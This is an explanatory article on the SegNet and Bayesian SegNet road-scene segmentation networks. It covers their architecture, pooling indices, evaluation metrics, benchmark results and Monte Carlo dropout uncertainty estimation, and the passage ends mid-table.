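# SegNet and Bayesian SegNet: Alex Kendall's early work on road-scene segmentation and uncertainty

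## The task, the authors and the two papers

SegNet is a neural network that assigns a class, such as road, car or pedestrian, to every pixel in a photograph. Bayesian SegNet is a version of the same network that also estimates the uncertainty of each pixel's classification. Both come from Roberto Cipolla's group in the engineering department at the University of Cambridge. Alex Kendall, then Cipolla's PhD student, worked on both with Cipolla and Vijay Badrinarayanan, and co-founded the self-driving company Wayve in 2017. The name SegNet covers both an early design, on which Kendall was not an author, and a November 2015 redesign, which a journal later published.

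### Labelling every pixel

The task is semantic segmentation, which labels each pixel of an image separately with a class such as road, car or pedestrian. A frame of 360 by 480 pixels, the size in the early SegNet experiments, therefore needs 172,800 labels. Given the same street scene, an image classifier would return one label for the whole picture, and an object detector would draw boxes around the cars and the people. Boxes work tolerably for cars but badly for road and pavement, which spread across the frame, and a driving system needs to locate the boundary between them.

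The University of Cambridge announced SegNet in *New smartphone-based system teaches machines to see*, which divided the design of an autonomous vehicle into three questions: where am I, what is around me, and what do I do next. SegNet addresses only the second, and only partly. Its labels carry no distances, and two pedestrians who overlap in the image merge into a single patch of "pedestrian" pixels. The car's planning system still depends on these labels, and Valiuddin and colleagues (2024), in *A Review of Bayesian Uncertainty Quantification in Deep Probabilistic Image Segmentation*, warn that misclassified objects can lead to critical errors in driving decisions.

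Segmentation needs a special kind of network because the networks that were good at classifying whole images relied on shrinking them. A typical shrinking step keeps only the largest value in each 2×2 window, which halves the width and height. After three such steps, each remaining cell stands for a block of 8×8 pixels. Badrinarayanan, Handa and Cipolla (2015) pointed out in *SegNet* that earlier systems copied each cell's result back over its block, which made the labels blocky. They instead split the network into two halves. An encoder shrinks the image into coarse features, and a decoder, which also learns from the training data, expands those features back to full resolution. SegNet's decoder uses pooling indices, the stored positions of the largest value in each 2×2 window.

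At the end of the decoder each pixel has one score per class, and a function called the softmax turns the scores into probabilities. If $z_k$ is the score for class $k$, then

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

so the probabilities are all positive and add up to 1. A pixel near the kerb with scores of 2 for pavement, 1 for road and 0 for cyclist gets probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, and the network labels it pavement. The 0.67 looks like a statement of confidence. How far anyone should trust it as one is the problem behind Bayesian SegNet.

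### Three ways to score the result

The obvious score is global accuracy, the share of all pixels that the network labels correctly. It has a serious flaw for street scenes, as a small invented example shows.

Suppose an image has 1,000 pixels: 500 of road, 300 of building, 190 of sky and 10 of a distant cyclist. Model A cannot recognize cyclists, so it labels those 10 pixels as road, but it labels the other 990 correctly. Its global accuracy is 99%. Model B labels all 10 cyclist pixels correctly but also labels 20 road pixels as cyclist, so its global accuracy is 98%. Model A scores higher even though a car relying on it would drive into the cyclist.

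Class average accuracy fixes this by computing accuracy for each class separately and then averaging, so the cyclist counts as much as the road. Model A gets 100%, 100%, 100% and 0%, for an average of 75%. Model B gets 96% on road and 100% on the rest, for an average of 99%. But B's sloppy outline now barely lowers its score, and a model could label even more of the road as cyclist before the score fell much.

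The third measure, mean intersection over union (mIoU), penalizes false alarms as well as misses. For each class, it divides the number of correctly labelled pixels by the number labelled as that class in the model's output, the ground truth or both, then averages the results over all classes. Model B's cyclist score falls to 10 out of 30.

| | Global accuracy | Class average accuracy | mIoU |
|---|---|---|---|
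| Model A (misses the cyclist) | 99% | 75% | 74.5% |
| Model B (finds the cyclist, loose outline) | 98% | 99% | 82.3% |

Real systems have behaved much like model A. Badrinarayanan, Handa and Cipolla compared several methods on Cambridge street scenes, including a 2012 technique called local label descriptors. It correctly labelled 73.6% of all pixels and 98.0% of road pixels, but only 1.09% of pedestrian pixels and 0.07% of cyclist pixels.

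Their own network had the highest global accuracy in the comparison (84.3%) and the highest class average (62.9%). But it got only 16.0% of cyclist pixels right, and seven of the eight other methods with a figure for that class did better. Averaging over classes makes a rare class count, but good results on other classes can still hide a failure on it. The redesigned network in *SegNet* (Badrinarayanan, Kendall and Cipolla, 2015) reached 90.4% global accuracy, but still only 36.5% for cyclists. Some of the gain presumably comes from data, since the later network trained on 3,433 images and the earlier one on 367.

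### CamVid, dropout and two kinds of uncertainty

Those street scenes come from CamVid, a set of driving-video frames in which people labelled every pixel by hand. Toyota first funded the work behind CamVid in 2007, according to a profile of Kendall in the University of Cambridge's *Alumni stories*. The footage includes both daylight and dusk. Both SegNet designs use 367 of the images for training and 233 for testing, with 11 classes. Road, sky and building pixels are roughly 40 to 50 times as common as those of pedestrians, poles, signs, cars and cyclists, so the choice of score matters a great deal. To compensate for the imbalance, Badrinarayanan, Handa and Cipolla gave rare classes more weight during training, in inverse proportion to their frequency.

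CamVid is tiny by present standards, and SegNet's designers gave the dataset's small size as one reason for choosing it. The first SegNet took about a week to train on 367 images with a single graphics card.

A network trained on few images may overfit, which means it learns the quirks of those images and does worse on new ones. The redesigned SegNet counters this with dropout, a standard remedy that switches off a random selection of the network's units at each training step so that the network cannot rely on any one of them. Engineers normally turn dropout off after training, but Bayesian SegNet keeps it on at test time (Monte Carlo dropout) and estimates uncertainty from how much its predictions vary between runs on the same image.

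Kendall's later work distinguishes model (epistemic) uncertainty, which is uncertainty about which model is right, from data (aleatoric) uncertainty, which comes from noise or ambiguity in the input. More training data can reduce model uncertainty but does not remove data uncertainty.

In an early experiment, Badrinarayanan, Handa and Cipolla trained a network only on CamVid and then tested it on KITTI, another set of road images. It did poorly, which they blamed on differences in lighting, and training on KITTI images largely fixed the problem. Model uncertainty is meant to flag this kind of failure. Extra training cannot remove uncertainty that comes from the data, such as uncertainty about what lies behind the glare in an overexposed patch of a photograph.

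### Who wrote what, and when

Badrinarayanan, Ankur Handa and Cipolla wrote the first SegNet paper, although people often describe SegNet as Kendall's work. They submitted it on 14 November 2014 to CVPR, one of the main computer vision conferences. The conference did not publish it, according to *SegNet (Semantic Segmentation)*, a blog review from Towards Data Science. They posted the paper online on 27 May 2015, with a footnote giving the original submission date. They had reason to include the date because a similar architecture had appeared online ten days earlier.

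That first network had four encoders and four decoders, trained one pair at a time, and took around two seconds per frame. The redesign kept the name and the pooling indices, but its encoder has the same layout as the 13 convolutional layers of VGG16, a well-known image classifier, and the whole network is trained at once. Kendall joined for this version, as second author after Badrinarayanan, and posted it online on 2 November 2015. Revisions followed in December 2015 and October 2016. The journal *IEEE Transactions on Pattern Analysis and Machine Intelligence* (TPAMI) published *SegNet* (2017) online on 2 January 2017 and in print that December. In his PhD thesis, *Geometry and Uncertainty in Deep Learning for Computer Vision* (2017), Kendall describes the SegNet sections as joint work with Badrinarayanan and Cipolla.

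Bayesian SegNet can more fairly be called Kendall's own project, because he is its first author, ahead of Badrinarayanan and Cipolla. The preprint of *Bayesian SegNet* (2015) went online in the same month as the redesign. Nearly two years later, in September 2017, the work was presented as a poster at the British Machine Vision Conference (BMVC) (Kendall, Badrinarayanan and Cipolla, 2017). By then Badrinarayanan had moved to the company Magic Leap. Both papers are dated 2017, but the ideas in them were public by the end of 2015.

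### The 2015 demo

Most people outside the field first heard of SegNet in December 2015, when the University of Cambridge announced a public demonstration while the group was presenting at a conference in Santiago, Chile. Anyone could upload a street photograph or search for a town, and the website would label the parts of the scene. The university said the system sorted objects into 12 categories in real time and labelled more than 90% of pixels correctly. Undergraduates had labelled 5,000 images by hand, which took about 30 minutes per image, or about 2,500 hours in total. Training the network then took two days.

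The figure of 5,000 does not match the paper, in which Badrinarayanan and colleagues describe a training set of 3,433 images. The announcement has no breakdown to explain the difference, and the smaller figure is the right one for judging the published results. The 90% also needs care because it is global accuracy, the share of all pixels labelled correctly. At about that level in the published tests, the network still mislabelled nearly two thirds of cyclist pixels.

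Cambridge said the system could not yet control a car, but suggested it might serve as a warning system, like the anti-collision devices already on some cars. Cipolla thought it was more likely to be used in a robotic vacuum cleaner in the short term. The system had been trained mostly on motorways and city streets, so it needed more work on rural, snowy and desert scenes.

The announcement's comparison with other sensors was looser. It said the two Cambridge systems (SegNet and a companion that works out a camera's position) did the same job as sensors costing tens of thousands of pounds, but SegNet's labels don't include distance, which a laser scanner measures.

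The press put more emphasis on the price. In the *Fortune* article *The Key to Perfecting Driverless Cars Could be Hiding in Your Smartphone*, Brueck (2015) reported the researchers' estimate that the system would cost no more than $100, while some of Google's sensors cost $80,000. Brueck also reported Kendall's view that the technology was almost road-ready in Cambridge, which is hard to reconcile with the university's own caution unless "road-ready" meant only the labelling. When Brueck tried the demo on photographs of a street near home, SegNet could not process them. Brueck does not explain whether the website or the network failed, so this is only an anecdote. Still, it is consistent with the KITTI result, because good performance on familiar streets was weak evidence of performance on others.

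### How often other researchers cite them

SegNet became one of the most cited papers in its field. Exaly's publication index *Roberto Cipolla* (2024) lists 11,162 citations for the journal paper as of 1 February 2024. That is about two fifths of all citations to Cipolla's 240 listed papers, and twelve times the 929 for the paper that introduced CamVid.

The only citation count available for Bayesian SegNet is a poor one. In May 2026, Rankless's profile *Alex Kendall*, which uses data from the open index OpenAlex, showed 60 citations for the paper's 2017 record. Rankless counts only citations from papers that have themselves been cited, and many researchers probably cite the 2015 preprint rather than the 2017 record. The profile also confuses Kendall with an education scholar of the same name, which makes its data less trustworthy. The figure of 60 is best treated as a minimum, and comparing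 it with SegNet's 11,162 would not be a sound way to judge the two papers' relative influence.

SegNet is cited well beyond research on driving. The *SegNet* page on the MaRDI portal, a database of mathematical research, lists 70 works that cite the software, including papers on seismic layers and on satellite images of France. Anyone who proposes a new segmentation network has to compare it with older ones, and SegNet is a convenient baseline because its code is public and its scores are well known. Exaly and Rankless don't separate papers that cite SegNet in order to beat it from papers that adopt its decoder, so their counts don't show how many of the thousands of authors who cite SegNet built on it.

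## SegNet: labelling every pixel with little memory

The redesigned SegNet of November 2015 has 26 convolutional layers, 13 in the encoder and 13 in the decoder, followed by a softmax that classifies each pixel. Its designers wanted a network that could draw accurate boundaries between classes and run on a small device. It saves memory mainly by passing the decoder the pooling indices instead of the feature maps they came from.

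### The encoder

A convolutional layer slides small filters across its input. At each position, a filter multiplies the numbers beneath it by learned weights and adds up the results. The sums form a new grid, called a feature map, with high values where the filter's pattern occurs. After each convolution, SegNet rescales the values to a common range (batch normalization) and sets the negative ones to zero. After every two or three convolutions, it shrinks the maps with 2×2 max-pooling, which also produces the pooling indices. After five pooling steps, each cell corresponds to a block of 32×32 pixels, and a 360×480 frame becomes a grid of about 11×15.

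Because the encoder copies VGG16's layout, Badrinarayanan and colleagues could start from weights that VGG16 had already learned on a large set of classified photographs. They left out VGG16's final fully connected layers, in which every unit has its own weight for every value in the layer before. These layers suit classifying a whole picture, but they hold most of the network's parameters. Removing them reduces the encoder from 134 million parameters to 14.7 million.

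Pooling discards detail, but it lets each deep cell draw on a wide area of the image. In the first SegNet, a cell in the fourth and deepest layer could draw on a 106×106-pixel patch. To see what that layer had learned, Badrinarayanan and colleagues kept only the most active of its 64 maps and set the rest to zero. The network still labelled nearly all the fixed scenery, but it filled the places where cars stood with classes such as pavement, so it had apparently learned what usually surrounds a car.

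### One window, worked by hand

Suppose that one window of an encoder feature map contains

$$\begin{pmatrix}1 & 3\\ 8 & 2\end{pmatrix}$$

If the largest value in a 2×2 window is an 8 at the bottom left, max-pooling passes the 8 to the next encoder layer and discards the other three values. SegNet also stores the 8's position, which takes two bits because there are four possible positions.

Much later, the matching decoder has to turn one value back into four. Say that value is 5 (it is no longer 8, because all the deeper layers have worked on it in between). The decoder puts the 5 in the stored position, with zeros around it:

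$$\begin{pmatrix}0 & 0\\ 5 & 0\end{pmatrix}$$

Three quarters of the enlarged map now consists of zeros, so the decoder convolves it with more filters to fill the gaps. Take a simple 3×3 filter with 1 at its centre, 0.5 at its sides and 0.25 at its corners. If the neighbouring windows contribute nothing, the result is

$$\begin{pmatrix}2.5 & 1.25\\ 5 & 2.5\end{pmatrix}$$

Copying the 5 into all four cells would have lost the strongest response's position at the bottom left. In the real network, training sets the filter weights, and each filter combines all the maps in its layer. The decoder enlarges the maps in five stages, one for each pooling step, and each stored position narrows down the location further.

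### How much memory the indices save

The obvious alternative is to keep the encoder's feature maps and hand them to the decoder whole. After the first pooling step there are 64 maps of 180×240 values. At 32 bits (4 bytes) per value they occupy

$$64 \times 180 \times 240 \times 4 \text{ bytes} \approx 11 \text{ MB}$$

Each of those values came from one pooling window, so storing its index takes 2 bits, compared with 32 bits for the value itself. The indices take up about 0.69 MB in total, one-sixteenth of the memory needed for the maps.

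Badrinarayanan and colleagues published a smaller figure for the indices, 0.17 MB, and kept it in the journal version. It would be right for maps that measure 180×240 *before* pooling, which have a quarter as many windows. But a 360×480 frame gives maps of 180×240 after the first pooling, and the 11 MB figure is for those pooled maps. The same mistake seems to affect their storage comparison, which puts the full maps at 64 times the size of the indices. The corrected ratio is smaller, but storing the indices still saves memory.

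### Two networks of similar shape

SegNet's designers took the idea of reusing pooling positions from a 2007 system by Marc'Aurelio Ranzato and others, which learned features from unlabelled images by reconstructing them. Noh, Hong and Han independently arrived at the same decoder in *Learning Deconvolution Network for Semantic Segmentation* (2015). Their network, now known as DeconvNet, is the similar architecture that appeared online ten days before the first SegNet paper. It records the position of each maximum in "switch variables" and has a decoder that mirrors its encoder. By their account, combining stored positions with learned filters works because the positions recover the structure of the particular object in the image, while the filters supply the typical shape of its class.

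DeconvNet keeps two fully connected layers and has about 252 million parameters. A separate method first proposes regions that may contain objects, then DeconvNet segments each region and merges the results. SegNet processes the whole frame in a single pass, which makes it simpler to train and run.

U-Net (Ronneberger, Fischer and Brox, 2015), designed for biomedical images such as electron micrographs of neurons, uses more memory than SegNet to give its decoder much more information. Like SegNet, it has a contracting path followed by an expanding one, but it passes entire feature maps across and stacks them next to the decoder's own. The device has to hold these maps in memory until the decoder needs them.

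### Making rare classes count in training

SegNet learns by minimizing the cross-entropy loss, which for each pixel is $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability that the network gave to the correct class. Common classes dominate this loss, so the redesign, like the first SegNet, gives rare ones more weight. Badrinarayanan and colleagues multiplied each pixel's loss by a weight for its true class,

$$w_c = \frac{\text{median class frequency}}{\text{frequency of class } c}$$

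a scheme known as median frequency balancing. If road made up 30% of the pixels, the median class 5% and cyclists 0.5%, the weights would be about 0.17, 1 and 10. An equally bad mistake on a cyclist pixel would cost 60 times as much as one on a road pixel.

They tested this on SegNet-Basic, a small version with four encoders and four decoders, trained on CamVid. Balancing raised its class average accuracy from 54.6% to 62.0% but lowered its global accuracy from 84.0% to 82.7%. Across the eight networks they tried, mIoU rose for six and fell slightly for the other two, presumably because favouring rare classes also produces more false positives.

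### Comparing decoders

SegNet-Basic existed mainly so that its designers could swap decoders while leaving the encoder alone. Their main comparison was with the fully convolutional network (FCN), the most widely used segmentation design of 2015. An FCN decoder compresses the encoder's maps to one per class, enlarges them with a learned filter and adds the compressed encoder maps of the same size. These are the results on the CamVid test images, with class balancing:

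| Decoder | What it receives from earlier encoder layers | Parameters (millions) | Time per image | mIoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bilinear interpolation | Nothing | 0.625 | 24 ms | 43.3% |
| FCN-Basic | Maps compressed from 64 to 11 | 0.65 | 24 ms | 47.3% |
| SegNet-Basic | Pooling indices | 1.425 | 53 ms | 47.7% |
| Large FCN-Basic, no maps | Nothing | 1.625 | 44 ms | 45.9% |
| Large FCN-Basic, full maps | All 64 maps | 1.625 | 45 ms | 50.1% |

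Bilinear interpolation, which fills in the missing pixels with a fixed formula, performed worst. SegNet-Basic and FCN-Basic performed equally well, but SegNet-Basic took twice as long.

The fairest test of the indices is against the two large FCN decoders, which are close to SegNet-Basic in size. Keeping the full feature maps raised the score by 4.2 points over keeping nothing, while keeping only the indices raised it by 1.8, a bit under half the benefit, using a sixteenth of the memory. Badrinarayanan and colleagues concluded much the same, recommending the full maps when there is enough memory and a compressed form when there isn't. Differences this small are weak evidence, though, because the researchers reported only one score for each decoder, from 233 test images, with no repeat runs.

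They also claimed that indices sharpen boundaries, but the evidence is mixed. They measured how well predicted outlines matched the true ones, with a tolerance of 0.75% of the image diagonal, about 4.5 pixels. SegNet-Basic scored 35.8, against 30.5 for the large FCN without maps. But a smaller version of SegNet-Basic scored 31.6, no better than the 32.0 of an FCN of the same size that used neither maps nor indices.

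Perhaps the most informative result is the gap between SegNet-Basic's mIoU on its own training images, 92.7%, and on the test images, 47.7%. Having only 367 images to learn from limited its test performance more than the choice of decoder did.

### The benchmark on 3,433 road images

For a larger test, Badrinarayanan and colleagues combined CamVid with three other datasets and trained the full SegNet and competing networks on 3,433 road images. One of these, DeepLab, predicts labels on a coarse 45×60 grid. Users often add a conditional random field (CRF), a clean-up step that tends to give similar neighbouring pixels the same label. All the networks used the same optimiser and learning rate and were tested on the CamVid test set. The table gives each network's best scores and the computing resources it used for one 360×480 image.

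| Network | mIoU | Boundary score | Time per image | Memory to run | Size on disk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SegNet | 60.1% | 46.8 | 422 ms | 1,052 MB | 117 MB |
| DeconvNet | 59.8% | 52.2 | 475 ms | 1,872 MB | 877 MB |
| DeepLab | 53.9% | 32.8 | 110 ms | 1,993 MB | 83 MB |
| DeepLab with CRF | 54.7% | 40.8 | not given | not given | not given |
| FCN | 52.0% | 33.2 | 317 ms | 1,806 MB | 539 MB |

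SegNet and DeconvNet, the two models that use pooling indices, performed much better than the others. Their mIoU was nearly the same, and DeconvNet produced better outlines, but it needed 260,000 training steps, compared with 140,000 for SegNet.

SegNet needed the least memory to run, but storing indices instead of full feature maps can explain only a small part of the saving. Across all five pooling steps, the full feature maps would take about 21 MB and the indices about 1.3 MB, a saving of about 20 MB. The gap between FCN and SegNet is 754 MB. More than half of that matches the difference in their size on disk, which comes mostly from the fully connected layers that SegNet leaves out.

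SegNet was slower than both FCN and DeepLab in Badrinarayanan and colleagues' own measurements, with DeepLab nearly four times as fast, although they described SegNet as "significantly smaller and faster than other competing architectures". At 422 ms per image, it handles fewer than three frames a second, which is hard to reconcile with the "real time" of the university's 2015 announcement. Software explains some of the slowness, as the later timings below show.

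Using the same training recipe for every network makes the accuracy ranking fairer in one way but may make it less fair in another, because the designers of the rival networks had often tuned special multi-stage recipes for them. Badrinarayanan and colleagues also altered two of the rivals, shrinking DeconvNet's fully connected layers so that it would fit in memory and changing a pooling step in DeepLab. They acknowledged that their experiment could not fully separate the effect of a network's design from that of the optimiser. Their account of class balancing also appears inconsistent. They wrote that they trained every network in this benchmark without it, because DeconvNet was hard to train with it, but elsewhere in the paper they reported the same SegNet scores, identical to the last digit, as the result of balanced training.

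SegNet lost its lead on indoor scenes. With 37 classes of furniture and fittings to label, it reached an mIoU of 31.8%, compared with 32.1% for DeepLab. It labelled 93% of floor pixels correctly but no floor-mat pixels. Its designers thought road scenes were easier because images from a car's camera always show the scene from about the same angle.

### Cityscapes, and the complaint about speed

Cityscapes, a benchmark of street scenes from 50 cities, provided an independent test of SegNet in 2016. Its organizers withhold the labels of the test images, and they invited several research groups to tune their own methods for the benchmark. *The Cityscapes Dataset for Semantic Urban Scene Understanding* (2016) reports an mIoU of 56.1% for the full SegNet and 57.0% for its basic version, the two lowest results among the invited methods. The organizers' own FCN scored 65.3%, and the best entry scored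 67.1%.

That reverses the order of SegNet and FCN in the Cambridge benchmark, but the conditions were far from equal. The SegNet entries used images shrunk by a factor of four, while the FCN used full-resolution images and was also trained on the validation images. Halving the resolution alone lowered the FCN's score by 3.4 points. The organizers concluded that, across their results, scores were lower when images were shrunk more, and SegNet's designers objected that the comparison was uncontrolled. Both points seem right, and neither benchmark shows which network is better.

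Another Cityscapes result weakens any claim about architecture even more, because better data helped more than a better decoder. The organizers took an FCN trained only on Cityscapes and tested it on CamVid. It reached a class average of 72.6%, compared with 62.9% for the first SegNet, which had trained on CamVid itself.

Criticism of SegNet's speed came the same year from Paszke, Chaurasia and colleagues (2016), in *ENet*. They argued that networks built on VGG16 were unusable on many battery-powered devices, which need more than 10 frames a second, and they offered a much smaller network as a replacement:

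| | SegNet | ENet |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 29.5 million | 0.37 million |
| Frames per second, Titan X graphics card | 14.6 | 135.4 |
| Frames per second, Jetson TX1 embedded board | 0.8 | 14.6 |
| Cityscapes mIoU | 56.1% | 58.3% |
| CamVid mIoU | 55.6% | 51.3% |

Both speeds are for images of 640×360 pixels. On the Titan X, SegNet took 69 ms per image, about a sixth of the time its designers had reported for a smaller image, so these figures depend heavily on hardware and software. The embedded board is the better guide to what a cheap device in a car could have done in 2016, and SegNet took more than a second per frame on it. At 1280×720 pixels it ran out of memory, even though SegNet had been promoted for its low memory use.

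ENet was still based on SegNet. Paszke and colleagues kept the pooling indices to save memory, but they paired a large encoder with a small decoder because they thought the decoder only needed to refine details. SegNet's designers had found that larger decoders did better, and ENet's lower mIoU on CamVid and on indoor scenes suggests that the small decoder reduced accuracy somewhat. Others nevertheless kept developing efficient networks, and by 2019 SegNet was well behind on accuracy, speed and size. The comparison in *ESNet* (2019) lists ICNet with 69.5% on Cityscapes at 30 frames a second, and ESNet with 70.7% at 63 frames a second and 1.7 million parameters.

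### Segmentation in 2025 and 2026

The leading designs now start from large pretrained networks. Many of these are vision transformers, which cut an image into patches and let each patch draw information from every other. With a strong enough encoder, a decoder is hardly needed, and one common test trains only a single linear layer on top of the pretrained features. *Growing to See* (2026) applies such a layer to ADE20K, a dataset with 150 classes of indoor and outdoor objects. Meta's DINOv3 family leads the ADE20K comparison in *Vision Pretraining for Dense Spatial Perception* (2026), with an mIoU of 54.8% for one of its smaller models and about 56% for the largest. None of these models uses a mirrored decoder like SegNet's.

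Other current systems do keep a substantial decoder. Mask2Former and SegFormer are common reference points, and *A3-FPN* (2026), which merges feature maps of several sizes, reports 81.5% on the Cityscapes validation images. SegNet's 56.1% was on the separate test images, so the two numbers aren't strictly comparable, but the 25-point gap is far too large to come from the difference in images alone. General-purpose models such as Segment Anything (SAM) and its successor SAM 2 outline objects in response to prompts like points or boxes. *Can Unsupervised Segmentation Reduce Annotation Costs for Video Semantic Segmentation?* (2026) describes them as foundation models for segmentation.

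Older encoder-decoder networks remain a common baseline for driving, though usually not SegNet. In *Backbone Matters*, Rassekh (2026) trained 52 combinations of encoder and decoder on BDD100K, a large collection of American driving video. The paper mentions SegNet as background, but none of the four decoders it tests uses pooling indices. VGG16, the encoder that SegNet borrowed, scored between 34.5% and 37.8% depending on the decoder, while the best combination, a feature-pyramid decoder with the newer EfficientNet-B4 encoder, scored 62.6%.

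Some medical imaging networks still use pooling indices to enlarge their feature maps, including FastSurfer, which segments brain scans, and FONDUE, which removes noise from them. In *Conservative & Aggressive NaNs Accelerate U-Nets for Neuroimaging* (2026), Gonzalez-Pepe, Sivakolunthu and colleagues ran FastSurfer ten times with tiny random rounding errors and found a weakness in the technique. Where the values in a window are almost equal, as in the empty background of a scan, a tiny error can change which one counts as the largest, so the stored position is arbitrary. About two thirds of the values in the affected layers were numerical noise, yet the final segmentations were still accurate. Gonzalez-Pepe and colleagues therefore marked the unstable positions and skipped the calculations on them, which removed about 30% of the convolutions with no measurable loss. A cloudless sky in a road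 scene would presumably give SegNet similarly arbitrary indices without harming the segmentation, since every pixel there has the same label.

SegNet is now used mostly in specialized work, where researchers have few images and want a simple network to modify. *U-NetMN and SegNetMN* (2025) uses it to segment satellite-style radar images, keeping the VGG16 layout and the pooling indices. *Enhanced SegNet with Integrated Grad-CAM for Interpretable Retinal Layer Segmentation in OCT* (2025) adapts it to scans of the retina's layers. That version keeps the pooling indices but also passes the encoder's full feature maps to the decoder, which takes up the memory that SegNet was designed to save.

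## Bayesian SegNet: measuring how unsure the network is at each pixel

SegNet's class probabilities all come from a single set of weights. Many other sets would fit CamVid's 367 training images about as well and might label a new street differently. Each pass of Monte Carlo dropout approximates one of these alternatives by running the network with some units randomly switched off.

A network can be uncertain even when its softmax probability is high. In *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, Gal and Ghahramani (2015) sketched a two-class problem in which the network's score keeps rising beyond the range of the training data. The softmax turns that large score into a probability of about 1, although no training example came from near that point. They also trained a network on carbon dioxide readings from Hawaii and extended its predictions far past the training data. Weight averaging (one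 pass with all units on) gave a confident but nonsensical result, while Monte Carlo dropout gave a nonsensical result with a wide margin of error.

### The posterior, and why nobody can compute it

Write $W$ for the network's weights, $X$ for the training images and $Y$ for their labels. Bayes' rule gives the probability of each possible set of weights once the data are known:

$$p(W \mid X, Y) = \frac{p(Y \mid X, W)\, p(W)}{\int p(Y \mid X, W')\, p(W')\, dW'}$$

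This is the posterior. The numerator is easy to calculate for any one set of weights. $p(W)$ is the prior, usually a bell curve around zero, and $p(Y \mid X, W)$ is the probability that a network with those weights gives to the correct labels. The denominator is hard to calculate because it adds up the same product over every possible set of weights. SegNet has 29.45 million weights, and the network is too non-linear for the integral to have a formula.

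The usual way round this is variational inference. It replaces the posterior with a simpler distribution $q(W)$ and adjusts $q$ until the two are as close as possible. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures the gap, and it is zero only when they match:

$$\mathrm{KL}(q(W) \,\|\, p(W \mid X,Y)) = \int q(W) \log \frac{q(W)}{p(W \mid X,Y)}\, dW$$

The unknown posterior is still in there, but substituting Bayes' rule splits the expression into three parts:

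$$\log p(Y \mid X) \;-\; \int q(W) \log p(Y \mid X, W)\, dW \;+\; \mathrm{KL}(q(W) \,\|\, p(W))$$

The first part contains the intractable integral, but it doesn't depend on $q$, so minimising the sum of the other two is enough. That sum is lower when the weights explain the labels well and higher when they are far from the prior.

Gal and Ghahramani's step was to choose a $q$ that engineers were already using. For each layer $i$ they set

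$$W_i = M_i \,\mathrm{diag}(z_i), \qquad z_{i,j} \sim \text{Bernoulli}(p_i)$$

where $M_i$ holds the learned weights and each $z_{i,j}$ is a random switch that is 1 with probability $p_i$ and 0 otherwise. Drawing a sample from this $q$ means switching off random units, which is dropout. With one random draw per training example, the second part of the KL expression becomes the ordinary cross-entropy loss with dropout on. The third becomes, approximately, a penalty on the squared size of the weights, which most engineers also use already, under the name weight decay. So anyone who trains a network with dropout and weight decay is already fitting $q$ to the posterior, and needs no extra parameters. Earlier methods based on bell curves doubled the number.

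In *Bayesian Convolutional Neural Networks with Bernoulli Approximate Variational Inference*, Gal and Ghahramani (2015) extended the argument to convolutional networks. They thanked Kendall, who was at the same university, for comments. They conceded that this $q$ is a "fairly weak approximation", and other researchers later disputed whether it should be called Bayesian.

By September 2015, two months before Bayesian SegNet, Kendall and Cipolla had tried the method on a network that estimates a camera's position and direction from a single photograph. Kendall's thesis compares that network's uncertainty with the size of its errors and with the distance from its training data.

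### Two pixels, worked by hand

Bayesian SegNet processes each image $T$ times. For each pixel, pass $t$ gives class $c$ a probability $p_c^{(t)}$. The system then computes, for $C$ classes,

$$\bar p_c = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t} p_c^{(t)}, \qquad v_c = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t}\left(p_c^{(t)} - \bar p_c\right)^2, \qquad u = \frac{1}{C}\sum_c v_c$$

The class with the highest mean $\bar p_c$ becomes the pixel's label. The variance $v_c$ is the uncertainty for class $c$, and the average of the variances, $u$, is the pixel's overall uncertainty.

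Suppose four passes over one pixel give these probabilities:

| | Pedestrian | Cyclist | Sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass 1 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Pass 2 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| Pass 3 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Pass 4 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Mean | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Variance | 0.065 | 0.065 | 0 |

The label is pedestrian and the overall uncertainty is 0.13 / 3, or about 0.043. At a second pixel, all four passes give (0.5, 0.4, 0.1). The mean and label are the same as at the first pixel, but the variance is zero.

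The thinned networks make different predictions for the first pixel, so more training data might reduce the uncertainty. The second pixel has data uncertainty: the networks all give pedestrian and cyclist nearly equal probabilities, perhaps because the pixel lies in a dark blur. In his thesis, Kendall also summarises uncertainty by the entropy of the mean probabilities, which measures how evenly they are spread. This entropy is the same for both pixels, so it doesn't distinguish the two kinds of uncertainty.

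The variance is useful for ranking pixels by uncertainty, but it is not a probability of error. Even if half the passes were certain of a pedestrian and half of a cyclist, the variance for each of those two classes would be only 0.25, and the average over CamVid's 11 classes would be 0.045. Kendall and his co-authors also tried counting how many passes agreed with the final label, but found that this gave a more all-or-nothing picture.

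### Where the dropout goes

*Bayesian SegNet* reports that using dropout in every convolutional layer, as theory recommends, restrained the network so much that it learned very slowly. The paper therefore tests several placements on the small SegNet-Basic, using CamVid. Each dropout layer switched off half of its inputs, the conventional rate, and sampling used 50 passes.

| Dropout placed after | Test mIoU, weight averaging | Test mIoU, sampling | Training mIoU |
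|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 46.4% | n/a | 92.7% |
| Last decoder only | 46.9% | 46.8% | 92.3% |
| Every decoder | 48.8% | 46.1% | 92.4% |
| Deepest encoder only | 53.1% | 53.2% | 91.2% |
| Every encoder | 53.4% | 54.0% | 86.3% |
| Every encoder and decoder | 54.2% | 54.0% | 80.6% |
| Two deepest encoders and decoders | 55.7% | 55.8% | 85.9% |

The central placement did best, so the full Bayesian SegNet has dropout in its six central units, three on each side. Its designers argue that the outer layers detect edges and corners, which hardly differ between plausible networks, while the deeper layers handle shape and context, which can differ more. This explanation is plausible, but the table supports it only weakly, because the top three placements are within two points of one another and a single dropout layer at the centre gave 6.7 of the 9.3 points gained by the best placement.

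The compromise also departs somewhat from the theory, because the weights in the outer layers have no distribution over them. The variance therefore leaves out any uncertainty about those weights.

### Scores and speed

On CamVid the full network improved greatly on the published SegNet scores, mostly on small and rare objects:

| | SegNet | Bayesian SegNet |
|---|---|---|
| mIoU | 50.2% | 63.1% |
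| Class average accuracy | 65.9% | 76.3% |
| Global accuracy | 88.6% | 86.9% |
| Signs | 29.5% | 67.9% |
| Cyclists | 30.7% | 54.6% |
| Pedestrians | 57.2% | 73.8% |
| Road | 97.6% | 93.8% |
| Buildings | 88.0% | 80.4% |

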